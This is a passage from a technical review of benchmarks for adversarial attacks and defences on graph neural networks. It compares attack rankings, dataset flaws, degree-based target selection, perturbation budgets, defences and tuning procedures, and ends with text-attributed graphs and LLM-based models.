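In each test on undefended models, Ngo and colleagues ranked their seven attacks by the number of misclassifications they caused, with rank 1 for the most, and averaged the ranks for each type of graph.

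| Attack | Average rank, homophilous graphs | Average rank, heterophilous graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND, the near-random baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack was the best attack on the citation graphs and the second worst on the Wikipedia graphs. With one link changed after training, it made an undefended GCN misclassify 29.60% of the target nodes on Cora but only 1.87% on Squirrel, where FGA reached 62.40%. Nettack also ranked worse on heterophilous graphs when the models were defended, with an average rank of 6.10 compared with 2.08 on homophilous graphs. L¹D-RND has a good average rank on heterophilous graphs, but its results there vary widely. Against the GCN on Squirrel, it averaged 24.93% with a standard deviation of 33 points.

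The effect of the budget also depended on the type of graph. Averaged over all attacks on undefended models, one change caused 33.96% misclassification on heterophilous graphs and 27.78% on homophilous ones. With five changes, misclassification was higher on homophilous graphs, at 52.21% compared with 46.86% on heterophilous ones.

Linking the target to a node of another class creates an unusual link on Cora but an ordinary one on Squirrel, which may be why Nettack loses its advantage. But GAB's comparison cannot show that heterophily is the cause, because its two groups of graphs differ in other ways. Chameleon and Squirrel have about 16 and 42 links per node, compared with one or two on the citation graphs. Models are also much less accurate on Chameleon and Squirrel. In tests by Platonov and colleagues, a GCN classified only 39% of Squirrel's nodes correctly, so many of its correct predictions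 probably have such small margins that a single change can overturn them. GAB also covers four undefended models on the citation graphs but only three on Chameleon and two on Squirrel.

The averages for defended models are even harder to interpret. With five changes allowed, attacks caused 23.33% misclassification on heterophilous graphs and 40.82% on homophilous ones, and Ngo and colleagues suggest that heterophilous graphs are more resistant. But some of the difference comes from GNNGuard, which deletes every link on Chameleon and so has no misclassifications under any attack there.

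### The duplicate pages in Chameleon and Squirrel

The nodes of Chameleon and Squirrel are English Wikipedia pages from December 2018. The original task was to predict each page's average monthly traffic, which later researchers sorted into five classes. Platonov and colleagues noticed large groups of nodes with exactly the same traffic and neighbours. One group in Chameleon has 92 nodes, all with a traffic figure of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Traffic figures in these datasets run from 0 to about 850,000, so this cannot be a coincidence. Such copies make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277.

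Copies from one group end up in both the training and test sets. A model can then classify a test node by matching its neighbours to those of a training node, without learning what makes pages popular. GraphSAGE, a standard graph neural network, correctly classified 74.89% of the copies in Chameleon and 46.17% of the other nodes. When Platonov and colleagues removed the copies, the ranking of the 17 models they tested changed completely.

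| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, copies removed | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.93% (1st) | 35.92% (10th) | 77.85% (1st) | 40.61% (4th) |
| GloGNN | 61.21% (3rd) | 35.11% (14th) | 70.04% (3rd) | 25.90% (17th) |
| GCN | 39.06% (6th) | 39.47% (2nd) | 50.18% (10th) | 40.89% (3rd) |

FSGNN and GloGNN are models designed for heterophilous graphs, and most of their apparent advantage came from the copies.

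GAB uses the original Squirrel and Chameleon graphs, which include copied nodes. The copies affect a robustness benchmark like GAB more than an ordinary one because GAB attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, and models classify copies correctly more often. If GraphSAGE's accuracies carry over, about 67% of the correctly classified nodes in Squirrel are copies, and about 72% in Chameleon. GAB trains on only 10% of the nodes, but a group of 92 copies would still have about nine in the training set. Attack success on these graphs therefore partly measures how easily a changed link stops the model from recognising a copy.

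Researchers have since handled the problem in several ways. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) keeps the original graphs for its main results and reports the filtered versions separately. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) uses the originals with a warning. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (2026) trains on both graphs but leaves them out of its main test results. *Revisiting the Message Passing in Heterophilous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) assembles ten datasets that cover a range of homophily and splits them all the same way.

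The filtered versions of Squirrel and Chameleon are not good replacements in a robustness benchmark. They have only 2,223 and 890 nodes, and their links barely improve accuracy. ResNet, which ignores the links, scored 36.55% on Squirrel and 36.73% on Chameleon, about three and four points below the GCN. A defence could ignore the links, lose those few points, and be immune to every attack that changes links.

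Platonov and colleagues collected new heterophilous graphs and required, among other things, that graph neural networks clearly beat ResNet on them. A robustness benchmark needs the same condition, because an attack on the links tests nothing if the model can do without them. Three of the new graphs are:

| Graph | Nodes | What the links join | Class to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 22,662 | Words in the Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire | Syntactic role |
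| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 | Products that people buy together | Product rating |
| Tolokers | 11,758 | Crowd workers who took part in the same tasks | Whether the worker was banned |

Tolokers also suits an adversarial test for another reason: a worker facing a ban has a motive to mislead the model.

These graphs would also show whether GAB's findings on defences hold for heterophilous graphs in general. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* reports that linked nodes tend to have similar features on Tolokers and Amazon-ratings, but not on Chameleon and Squirrel. A defence that deletes links between dissimilar nodes might therefore keep most of the links on Tolokers, despite its heterophily. A benchmark should include at least one heterophilous graph where linked nodes have similar features and one where they don't. It should also include at least one heterophilous graph with few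 links per node, to separate the effect of heterophily from that of density.

### Four ways to pick target nodes

Several selection schemes use the classification margin, which measures how confidently a model classifies a node correctly. If $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ at node $v$, and $y$ is the true class, the margin is

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and the next most likely class 0.3, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means the prediction is already wrong. A node with a small positive margin is close to the boundary between classes, so an attacker usually needs fewer changes to flip the prediction.

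| Scheme | Number of targets | How it picks them |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues | 40 | The 10 highest margins, the 10 lowest margins among correctly classified nodes, and 20 at random |
| GAB, by Ngo and colleagues | 50 | 10 each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, and 10 at random, all classified correctly |
| The 2022 study, by Mujkanovic and colleagues | 120 | 20 each with degree 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25 |
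| GRB, by Zheng and colleagues | 30% of all nodes | Three equally large test sets with low, medium and high degree |

Nettack's scheme for choosing target nodes became the standard for attacks on single nodes. Ngo and colleagues object that it may select too few nodes with many links, which are harder to attack, and could therefore make attacks look stronger than they are.

GAB's scheme errs in the other direction. With 80% of PubMed's nodes in the test set, about 15,800 in total, the ten with the highest degree still make up a fifth of the score. The overall misclassification rate averages over groups whose sizes the designer chose, so it does not estimate the attack's success on a typical node. The results for each group are more informative.

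The margin also depends on the model. GAB picks its targets after training each victim, so two defences may face different nodes, and their scores may differ partly for that reason. Selection by degree uses only the clean graph, so every model can face the same targets.

Zheng and colleagues rank all nodes by degree, drop the lowest 5% and the highest 5%, and divide the rest into three equal parts. From each part they draw a test set of 10% of all nodes. They label these sets easy, medium and hard to attack. The labels are not comparable across graphs, because average degrees differ.

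| Graph | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.53 | 2.96 | 5.23 |
| CiteSeer | 1.01 | 1.74 | 3.82 |
| Flickr | 5.00 | 6.02 | 11.03 |
| Reddit | 29.23 | 68.36 | 150.99 |
| AMiner | 1.99 | 5.12 | 13.25 |

The hard nodes on CiteSeer have fewer links than the easy nodes on Flickr, and the easy nodes on Reddit have more links than the hard nodes on any other graph. The "easy" and "hard" labels are useful for comparing models on one graph, but comparing graphs requires the node degrees.

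### How much degree matters

GRB's results on AMiner show the effect. Under TDGIA, an attack that adds new nodes, the accuracy of the undefended graph attention network fell from 59.88% to 42.40% on the easy nodes, from 68.41% to 62.47% on the medium ones, and from 75.76% to 75.03% on the hard ones.

Ngo and colleagues measured how GAB's results change when degree becomes one of the criteria for choosing targets. Attack success fell by an average of 9.80 percentage points, with drops of 6.93 on Cora, 7.51 on CiteSeer and 14.97 on PubMed. The largest drop they highlighted was for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes allowed, at 26.3 points under evasion and 25.97 under poisoning. A paper that used Nettack's 40 targets could therefore report a much stronger attack than one that used GAB's 50, even with the same code and graph.

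They also broke down misclassification by exact degree. These are the average rates for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against undefended models, under evasion:

| Degree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| CiteSeer | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The rates clearly fall overall as degree increases, but not steadily. On Cora they rise again to 0.47 at degree 12, though the standard deviation there is 0.41, probably because few nodes have exactly twelve links. Attacks on features follow the same trend, succeeding on 94.85% of the low-degree targets and 11.92% of the high-degree ones.

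### Why the degree effect depends on the budget

GAB sets an absolute budget of one to five changes per target, whatever its degree. One change equals 100% of the links of a node with one neighbour, but about 7% for a node with fourteen. Misclassification may therefore fall as degree rises because high-degree nodes are harder to attack in themselves, or because the attacker has too few changes to alter their neighbourhoods much.

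The small example from the first section separates the two. There, one link to a node scoring −3 flipped a target with two neighbours and an average score of 0.5, but not one with eight neighbours and the same average. With ten neighbours, the target's eleven scores add up to 5.5. After the same link the average is

$$\frac{5.5 - 3}{12} \approx 0.208$$

and the target stays in class A. A second such link lowers the average to about −0.04 and moves it to class B.

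In general, suppose the target has $d$ neighbours and an average score $s$, and the attacker adds $k$ links to nodes that score $-m$. The new average is

$$\frac{(d+1)\,s - k\,m}{d+1+k}$$

which reaches zero or less when $k \ge (d+1)\,s/m$. With $s = 0.5$ and $m = 3$, the attacker needs at least $(d+1)/6$ links.

| Degree of the target | Links needed | Share of its degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
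| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 40 | 7 | 17.5% |
| 100 | 17 | 17% |

The number of links an attacker must change to flip a target's predicted class grows in proportion to the target's degree, apart from rounding. With a budget of one change, the attacker flips every target with up to five neighbours and none with more. With a budget equal to the target's degree, the attacker flips all of them. The model is the same in both cases, so the apparent robustness of high-degree nodes comes only from the choice of budget.

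Mujkanovic and colleagues set each budget as a percentage of the target's degree, up to 200%, so a 70% budget allows seven changes to a node with ten neighbours. They found that attack success was independent of degree if and only if the budget was relative. At 100%, one change to targets with one link flipped the same fraction as five changes to targets with five links. At 200%, their attacks flipped nearly every target.

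Ngo and colleagues' finding does not contradict GAB's. They conclude that future defences might protect low-degree nodes first, which is reasonable if each change takes the attacker effort or money. A fraudster who has to create or buy every fake link can change the model's prediction for a new account much more easily than for a popular one. But GAB's results do not show that a graph neural network processes the neighbours of high-degree nodes more robustly.

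An absolute budget measures what an attacker with fixed resources can do, while a relative budget measures what share of a node's neighbourhood must be altered to change the prediction. For a hub with 500 links, a relative budget of 100% allows 500 changes, which few real attackers could make unnoticed.

### Budgets for a whole test set

Attacks on a whole test set share one budget among all the targets, and the attacker decides how to spread it. GRB limits changes to existing links to a percentage of all the links in the graph, which works like a relative budget. If the limit were 5%, the attacker could make 257 changes on GRB's Cora, or about one for every three test nodes. On Reddit the same limit would allow about 580,000 changes, or eight per test node. Both rates are about a tenth of the average degree of the test nodes. The same number of changes on both graphs would be far harsher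 on Cora than on Reddit.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that when nodes share an attack budget, nodes of every degree fail at about the same rate, whatever the size of the budget. GRB's injection results on AMiner look different, perhaps because GRB attacks its easy, medium and hard nodes as separate sets. The sets are equally large, so if each has the same limit on injected links, the attacker can add the same number of links per target in each set, even though the hard targets already have almost seven times as many links as the easy ones.

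Zheng and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods stayed nearly the same when they varied the limits, and decided that one fixed limit was enough for a leaderboard. For attacks on single nodes, however, the budget partly determines which attack is best. On GAB's homophilous graphs, under evasion, PR-BCD was most often the best attack when one change was allowed, in 4 of 12 tests, but Nettack was best in 36 of 48 tests with two to five changes. A benchmark of attacks on single nodes should therefore report several budgets.

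### What to report

A benchmark of attacks on single nodes should report misclassification separately for each band of node degrees, under both fixed budgets (such as one, two and five changes) and budgets proportional to the target's degree (such as 25%, 50% and 100%). Readers can then trust a ranking of defences that holds in every band and under both kinds of budget, and can see when a defence leads only on low-degree nodes with one change allowed.

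The degree bands used by Mujkanovic and colleagues are a good start for citation networks, but they stop at 25 links. On Reddit, even GRB's easy nodes average 29 links, so dense graphs need higher bands, for example 50 to 100 links and 200 or more. The suite should attack all models on the same target nodes, drawn by degree from the test set before any model is trained.

Some readers will want one number for a typical node. The designer can calculate it from the bands by weighting each one by its true size,

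$$\hat r = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, r_b$$

where $r_b$ is the misclassification rate in band $b$, $n_b$ is the number of test nodes in that band and $n$ is the number in all bands together. The bands have to cover every degree for this to work, so the gaps in the 2022 study's bands (degree 4, for instance) would need filling.

Each band also needs enough targets. If the true misclassification rate is $p$, the standard error of a rate measured on $n$ independently drawn nodes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a rate of 50%, that is 16 percentage points for the ten nodes in each of GAB's groups and 11 points for twenty nodes. Repeating the draw on several random splits reduces the error, but a band needs about 400 distinct nodes before it falls to 2.5 points. Some bands on small graphs will have fewer. Cora, for example, has few nodes with more than fifteen links. When a band is too small, the benchmark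 should report the number of nodes beside the rate or merge the band with its neighbour.

A benchmark that uses relative budgets must also state how it rounds them. If the budget is 50% of a node's degree, the attacker gets half a change for a node with one link. Rounding down allows no changes, while rounding up lets the attacker delete the node's only link.

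## Choosing and tuning the models and defences under attack

After choosing the attacker, the graphs and the target nodes, a benchmark designer must decide which models to attack, which defences to add, and how to tune them. Results for one model often do not carry over to another, and changing the settings can shift a result by more than the difference between rival attacks.

### How the main architectures combine neighbours

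The standard architectures differ mainly in how a node takes in its neighbours' features. The table uses the small example from the first section, in which the target scores 1, its neighbours score 1 and −0.5, and an attacker links it to a node that scores −3. A result above zero means class A.

| Architecture | How it combines the scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Averages the node and its neighbours (a plain average here) | 0.5 | −0.375 |
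| GraphSAGE | Averages the neighbours alone, then combines the result with the node's own score (half and half here) | 0.625 | 0.083 |
| GIN | Adds everything up | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| GAT | Takes a weighted average with learned weights (here 0.1 for the attacker's node and 0.3 for the others) | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| PNA | Computes several statistics, such as the mean, maximum and minimum, and combines them | maximum 1, minimum −0.5 | maximum 1, minimum −3 |

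GraphSAGE still classifies the target correctly after the first bad link because half of its result comes from the node itself. A second link to a node scoring −3 lowers the result to −0.19 and moves the target to class B. GAT classifies the target correctly after the first link only if its learned weights happen to give the attacker's node little influence. If they give that node 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the result is −0.9, which is worse than the plain average.

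When the cut-off is zero, summing and averaging the scores always give the same classification, because dividing by the number of scores does not change the sign. They can differ once the model learns another cut-off. In the example, adding a harmless neighbour that scores 1 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.625 but the sum from 1.5 to 2.5. A GIN uses the sum, so an attacker can shift its result substantially by changing how many neighbours a node has.

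Models with the same architecture name can use different aggregations. In GAB, Ngo and colleagues let the GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE each use a sum, a mean or a maximum, whichever scored best on the validation nodes. A "GCN" in their results may therefore use a maximum on one random split and a mean on another. Under attack, a maximum behaves very differently from a sum or a mean. In the example, it stays at 1 however low the attacker's node scores, but a single high-scoring node is enough to push it up. A benchmark that tunes the aggregation should report which one it selected.

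### Robustness rankings change with the graph

Ngo and colleagues call GraphSAGE the most resilient of their undefended models. Against Nettack after retraining, its misclassification rate averaged 47.97% over three citation graphs and five budgets, while the other three models averaged between 53.4% and 57.4%. The comparison changes when the average is split by graph.

| Victim, under Nettack poisoning, average of one to five changes | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
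|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 53.84% | 53.92% | 52.64% |
| GIN | 59.12% | 59.70% | 47.84% |
| GraphSAGE | 54.24% | 53.55% | 36.13% |

On Cora and CiteSeer, GraphSAGE is no more robust than the GCN. Nearly all of its lead comes from PubMed.

GRB's rankings also vary by graph, but Zheng and colleagues found that GAT and GIN did well on several of the five graphs, and suggested that this is because they can represent more complicated functions. Another explanation is that every GRB attack that needs a surrogate uses a GCN, which matches the architecture of a GCN victim but not that of a GAT or GIN victim.

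They also found that APPNP was sensitive to changes in the graph. APPNP first computes predictions $H$ from each node's own features and then spreads them over the links in repeated steps,

$$Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A} Z^{(k)} + \alpha H$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the table of averaging weights and $\alpha$ is the share of its own prediction that a node keeps at each step. GRB sets $\alpha = 0.01$ and takes ten steps, so $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, of the final result has travelled ten links. With $\alpha = 0.1$ that share would be 35%. The result may therefore say as much about the setting as about the architecture. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, tuned APPNP on validation nodes and found it among the most robust models when the attacker changed links before training. GRB's attacker added nodes after training, so the two results can both be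 right, but neither supports calling APPNP robust or fragile in general.

### The surrogate-by-victim grid

A transfer attack involves two models, the surrogate and the target, so a benchmark that fixes one of them covers only part of the problem. GAB fixes the surrogate, using a simplified GCN for SGA and a GCN for the other five attacks that need a surrogate. These are GAB's results on Cora with two changes made after training.

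| Attack, computed on a GCN | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 53.87% | 40.53% | 35.47% | 43.07% |
| FGA | 46.13% | 31.07% | 31.07% | 40.40% |
| Nettack | 49.60% | 45.20% | 41.87% | 49.87% |

PR-BCD, an attack built for large graphs, is the strongest of the three attacks against the GCN, but it is 11 to 18 points weaker against the other victim models. Nettack weakens by at most 8 points and is stronger than PR-BCD against all of them. Both attacks use a GCN surrogate, so the drop depends on the attack as well as on the mismatch between surrogate and victim.

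With larger budgets PR-BCD also falls behind FGA. With five changes on Cora, it misled GraphSAGE on 51.07% of the targets and PNA on 52.13%, compared with 55.33% and 62.80% for FGA. Averaged over the three citation graphs and all budgets, PR-BCD ranked 2.47 among the seven attacks when the victim was the GCN, ahead of FGA at 3.40. It ranked behind FGA on the other three victims, though only slightly on GIN (3.73 compared with 3.60). Transfer does not explain the whole gap, because on PubMed PR-BCD trails FGA even when the victim is a GCN.

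A benchmark can separate these effects by computing each attack on every architecture and applying it to every victim. Let $R_{s,v}$ be the misclassification rate of victim $v$ on graphs perturbed by an attack computed on surrogate $s$. With four architectures, the grid has sixteen entries per attack and budget. The diagonal entries, where $s$ and $v$ share an architecture, measure the attack's success when the attacker guesses the victim's architecture correctly, and the average of the others measures its success after a wrong guess. A benchmark should compare victims by the largest entry in each victim's column, so that a GCN does not rank last merely because attacks are usually computed on a GCN.

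The grid must use the same target nodes for every victim. Under evasion it takes little extra computation, because the attack runs once per surrogate and each victim only has to make predictions. Poisoning requires retraining the victim for every entry, so a designer short of computing time might fill in the whole grid for evasion but only the diagonal and one mismatched surrogate for poisoning.

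Even on the diagonal, the attacker does not have full knowledge of the victim, because the attacker's copy has its own training run and settings. In GAB the architectures can also differ, because the surrogate GCN always sums over neighbours with the usual weights, while tuning may have selected a mean or a maximum for the victim GCN.

### How seven defences work

Defences clean the graph, change the training or change the architecture. GAB adapts a finer version of this taxonomy from Mujkanovic and colleagues and includes at least one defence from each branch.

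**Jaccard filtering** cleans the graph before training. For each pair of linked papers, it divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either, and deletes the link if the result is at or below a threshold. Two papers with 20 words each and 3 in common score 3/37, or 0.08. GAB describes the rule backwards, as deleting links whose score exceeds the threshold. The filter needs features that record which words are present or absent, so it has to be adapted for numerical features.

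**GARNET** rebuilds the graph from the top singular components of its adjacency matrix, which capture the strongest patterns in the links. It represents each node by its position in these components, connects it to the nodes closest to it, and uses a probabilistic model to prune unimportant links. A few malicious links barely affect the strongest patterns, so the rebuilt graph tends to leave them out.

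GRAND changes how the model is trained. It deletes the features of a random half of the nodes, spreads the remaining features along the links, and repeats this to produce several versions of the data. Training penalises the model when its predictions differ between versions, which pushes it towards predictions that do not depend on any one neighbour.

**GNNGuard** compares the features of linked nodes in every layer, gives similar neighbours more weight and cuts off dissimilar ones. It also carries forward part of the previous layer's weights, because abrupt changes in the graph between layers can make training unstable.

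**RobustGCN** represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a fixed vector. It gives less weight to neighbours with high variance, on the assumption that attacked nodes will have higher variance.

**ElasticGNN** and **RUNG** replace the average. An average is the value that minimises the sum of squared differences from a node's neighbours, so the pull of each neighbour grows with its distance. If $y$ is the difference across a link, the three penalties and their pulls are

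$$\begin{aligned}
\text{squared:}\quad & y^2, && \text{pull } 2|y| \\
\text{absolute:}\quad & |y|, && \text{pull } 1 \\
\text{RUNG's:}\quad & |y| - \tfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} \text{ up to } |y|=\gamma, \text{ then constant}, && \text{pull } 1-\tfrac{|y|}{\gamma}, \text{ then } 0
\end{aligned}$$

In the small example, the target is 1.5 away from its honest neighbour at −0.5 and 4 away from the attacker's node. The squared penalty gives them pulls of 3 and 8. The absolute penalty gives both a pull of 1, so an extreme node has no more influence than an ordinary one, though the pulls from many bad links still add up. ElasticGNN combines these two penalties. RUNG's penalty with $\gamma = 3$ gives the honest neighbour a pull of 0.5 and the attacker's node none. An attacker facing RUNG therefore has to use nodes closer to the target, and these cannot pull the target past their own scores.

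GAB also includes GCORN and NoisyGNN. GCORN keeps the model's weight matrices close to orthonormal so that a small change in the input cannot grow large as it passes through the layers. NoisyGNN adds random noise.

### Comparing defences with a change of architecture

The table gives misclassification rates after one link is changed and the victim model is retrained, averaged over GAB's seven attacks. Ngo and colleagues report these averages for the defended models. The averages for the two undefended models were calculated from their results for each attack.

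| Model | Type | Cora | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Undefended | 29.45% | 41.56% |
| GraphSAGE | Undefended | 25.66% | 32.29% |
| Jaccard filtering | Cleans the graph | 24.03% | No result |
| GARNET | Cleans the graph | 20.51% | 21.92% |
| GRAND | Changes the training | 20.78% | 9.52% |
| GCORN | Changes the training | 22.66% | 19.90% |
| NoisyGNN | Changes the training | 26.07% | 61.77% |
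| GNNGuard | Changes the architecture | 8.22% | 31.36% |
| RobustGCN | Changes the architecture | 30.15% | 33.71% |
| ElasticGNN | Changes the architecture | 25.67% | 25.14% |
| RUNG | Changes the architecture | 18.81% | 13.63% |

On Cora, RobustGCN did no better than an ordinary GCN. ElasticGNN and NoisyGNN did no better than an undefended GraphSAGE, and Jaccard filtering beat it by less than two points. On Squirrel, NoisyGNN did much worse than no defence. If a benchmark compared these defences only with a GCN, some would appear to provide a gain that a user could get by switching architecture. The comparison is rough, because GAB picks its target nodes separately for each model, but it is a good reason to include several undefended architectures.

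GAB's summary of these results marks the highest rates in bold as the best performance. This suits a ranking of attacks, but here it highlights the weakest defences. The text also describes GRAND as deteriorating sharply when its rate falls from 19.05% on homophilous graphs to 3.33% on heterophilous ones, although a lower rate means fewer successful attacks. The GNNGuard figure for Squirrel is the same under evasion and poisoning, including the standard deviation, so one may be a copying error.

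### Adversarial training, the missing baseline

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. In the ideal version the weights $\theta$ solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

where $\Phi(G)$ is again the set of graphs that the budget permits. GRB's version trains the model normally for a few rounds, then repeats two steps. A quick gradient attack adds malicious nodes to the training graph, and the model takes a training step on the altered graph, scored only on the original training nodes. The next round discards those malicious nodes and computes new ones.

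Zheng and colleagues also adapted layer normalisation, which rescales each node's features separately by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They apply it to the input and after every graph layer except the last. An attacker gains nothing by multiplying all of a fake node's features by ten, because the rescaling undoes it. They conclude that both layer normalisation and adversarial training outperform earlier purpose-built defences, though their leaderboards support this more clearly for adversarial training.

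| Model | AMiner, no attack | AMiner, TDGIA attack | Cora, SPEIT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT with adversarial training | 67.93% | 67.69% | 85.35% |
| RobustGCN with adversarial training | 65.76% | 63.62% | 85.21% |
| RobustGCN | 65.85% | 61.99% | 79.85% |
| Simplified GCN with layer normalisation | 66.68% | 62.20% | 75.65% |
| GCN with layer normalisation | 66.20% | 60.38% | 59.45% |
| GIN with layer normalisation | 65.59% | 59.59% | 64.75% |

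All accuracies here are over the whole test set, and both attacks, TDGIA and SPEIT, add nodes after training. RobustGCN, a purpose-built defence, beats most of the models that rely on layer normalisation alone. Adversarial training works best on GAT and also improves RobustGCN, but it does not guarantee robustness. With it, TAGCN, another standard architecture, reached only 57.24% on AMiner under TDGIA, barely above the undefended GAT's 56.63%, and GIN reached 63.05% on Cora under SPEIT.

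The defender in these tests also had an advantage missing from the scenario's description. The training attack used the same number of links per fake node as the test attack and almost exactly the same range of features. On AMiner, for example, it injected 500 nodes with 100 links each, which was also the test attacker's limit for each of the three groups of target nodes. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so a benchmark should train with one budget and test with several, including larger ones.

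GAB omits adversarial training, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did. Ngo and colleagues explain that adversarial training needs the clean graph, which a defender usually lacks when the attacker has poisoned the data. That is a fair reason to omit it from poisoning tests, but not from GAB's evasion tests, where every model trains on the clean graph.

GAB's transductive design is the main obstacle to evaluating adversarial training there, because a model can appear robust by memorising the clean graph, as Gosch and colleagues showed. GRB's inductive tests prevent this. Adversarial training therefore belongs in an inductive evasion test, and leaving it out would mean comparing new defences with weak baselines.

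### What tuning does to the results

For each of five random splits, GAB trains every victim model under many combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and keeps the combination with the best accuracy on the validation nodes. The target nodes come from the test set, so they do not affect the choice. Earlier papers on attacks mostly used one fixed combination.

Ngo and colleagues ran the attacks with and without this step. The misclassification rates differed by between −16.40 and +19.07 points, with a mean absolute difference of 5.19 points. With one change on Cora after training, four of the attacks (FGA, GOttack, PGD and Nettack) misled a GCN at rates between 27.87% and 29.60%. The choice of settings can easily change the ranking of attacks this close together.

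Tuned victims were generally more vulnerable on Cora and CiteSeer. For instance, the success of SGA against GIN after retraining differed by an average of 15.27 points between the tuned and untuned settings. On PubMed, however, tuning sometimes made models more robust, especially GraphSAGE. Tuning also lowered the success of the near-random baseline L¹D-RND against GIN and GraphSAGE by an average of 9.15 points, which dropped its average rank by 2.74 places. Because Ngo and colleagues tuned the surrogates as well as the victims, their comparison does not separate the effect of a different victim from that of a better-informed attacker.

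Tuning can change a model's robustness without changing its clean accuracy, which doesn't show how much the model depends on its links. In the GraphSAGE row of the first table, the node's own score counts for half. If it counted for only a fifth, the result would be 0.4 (class A) before the attack and −0.467 (class B) after it. Both settings classify the target correctly on the clean graph, so validation accuracy gives no reason to prefer the safer weight of one half.

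GAB's search was also uneven, with 4,374 combinations of settings for GRAND and 2,187 for the GCN, but 48 for GNNGuard, 27 for GCORN and 6 for Jaccard filtering. A model with more combinations has more chances to reach a high validation score, through luck as well as merit. Giving every model the same number of randomly drawn combinations would be fairer. Other researchers have found that the starting weights can also affect robustness. Ngo and colleagues did not tune them, but a benchmark should at least record them.

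### Tuning for accuracy or for robustness

GAB chooses settings $\lambda$ for clean accuracy, including for the defences:

$$\lambda_{\text{clean}} = \arg\max_\lambda \; \mathrm{acc}_{\text{val}}(f_\lambda, G)$$

Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned their defences for robustness while holding clean accuracy constant, which amounts to

$$\lambda_{\text{robust}} = \arg\max_\lambda \; \mathrm{acc}_{\text{val}}(f_\lambda, G'_{\text{attack}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{val}}(f_\lambda, G) \ge a_0$$

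where $a_0$ is the required level of clean accuracy.

Clean tuning estimates how a defence performs for a user who installs it and tunes it as usual, but it is a poor measure of what the defence can do. Many defences have a setting that controls their strength, and stronger protection often slightly lowers accuracy on the clean graph. A search that rewards only clean accuracy will therefore tend to choose the weakest protection available. GAB avoids part of this problem by fixing some of these settings (GRAND always deletes the features of half the nodes, and GARNET always uses the same pruning threshold), but it does not search for their best values.

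Tuning each defence for robustness suits a study that sets out to break defences, because nobody can then blame a failure on bad settings. However, the settings may overfit to the attack used for tuning, so a benchmark that tunes this way should use one attack on the validation nodes and different ones on the test nodes.

A benchmark should report results under both tuning procedures where resources allow, because comparing them shows which defences are robust only when tuned for it. Such defences need a user who knows how to tune them for attacks. If the benchmark reports only one procedure, clean tuning suits a comparison of undefended models, and tuning for robustness at a fixed clean accuracy suits a comparison of defences.

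### Models that read text

In many graphs each node comes with text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. Lei and colleagues used ten such graphs from four domains to compare standard graph neural networks, defended ones and language models that take in the graph. Two of the language-model approaches rely mainly on text. SFT-neighbor fine-tunes the model on prompts containing a node's text and its neighbours' information, and GraphGPT also uses instruction tuning. A third, LLaGA, gives the model numerical summaries of the graph, which training aligns with the model's representation of text. All three build on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so the results may not hold for much stronger current models.

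Other benchmarks could copy several of the study's choices. It paired evasion attacks with inductive tests and poisoning attacks with transductive ones, so that models could not appear robust by memorising the clean graph. It left out models whose clean accuracy was far below the rest. Its main results used strong attacks, because under weak ones the ranking mostly reflected clean accuracy.

| Attack | Before training | After training |
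|---|---|---|
| On links | Changes up to 30% of the links | Changes up to 20% of the links |
| On text | Rewrites the text of 80% of training nodes | Rewrites the text of 40% of test nodes |

A language model wrote the replacement texts. Lei and colleagues report mainly average ranks across the graphs.

When attacks changed links after training, SFT-neighbor beat most of the purpose-built defences, and GraphGPT did about as well. LLaGA was weaker, probably because it depends more heavily on the graph. Under poisoning, the language models did worse relative to the other methods, and methods that spread information over several steps, including APPNP, did best.

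Attacks on text nearly reversed the ranking. When the text was changed after training, GNNGuard and RUNG, which had resisted changes to links, were vulnerable, as were SFT-neighbor and GraphGPT. Plain GCNs and GATs held up well. When the attacker rewrote training texts, SFT-neighbor lost 25% of its accuracy on CiteSeer, while most graph neural networks lost between 5% and 10%.

A model can resist bad links by relying on the node's own text, or resist bad text by relying on the node's neighbours. Defences that cut links to dissimilar neighbours take the first approach. If an attacker rewrites a paper's abstract so that it no longer resembles its neighbours, these defences will remove the links that could correct the mistake. Text attacks also make robustness harder to judge. When a node's whole text has changed, a model that keeps the old class is correct by the benchmark's labels, but this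 may be because it makes little use of the text.

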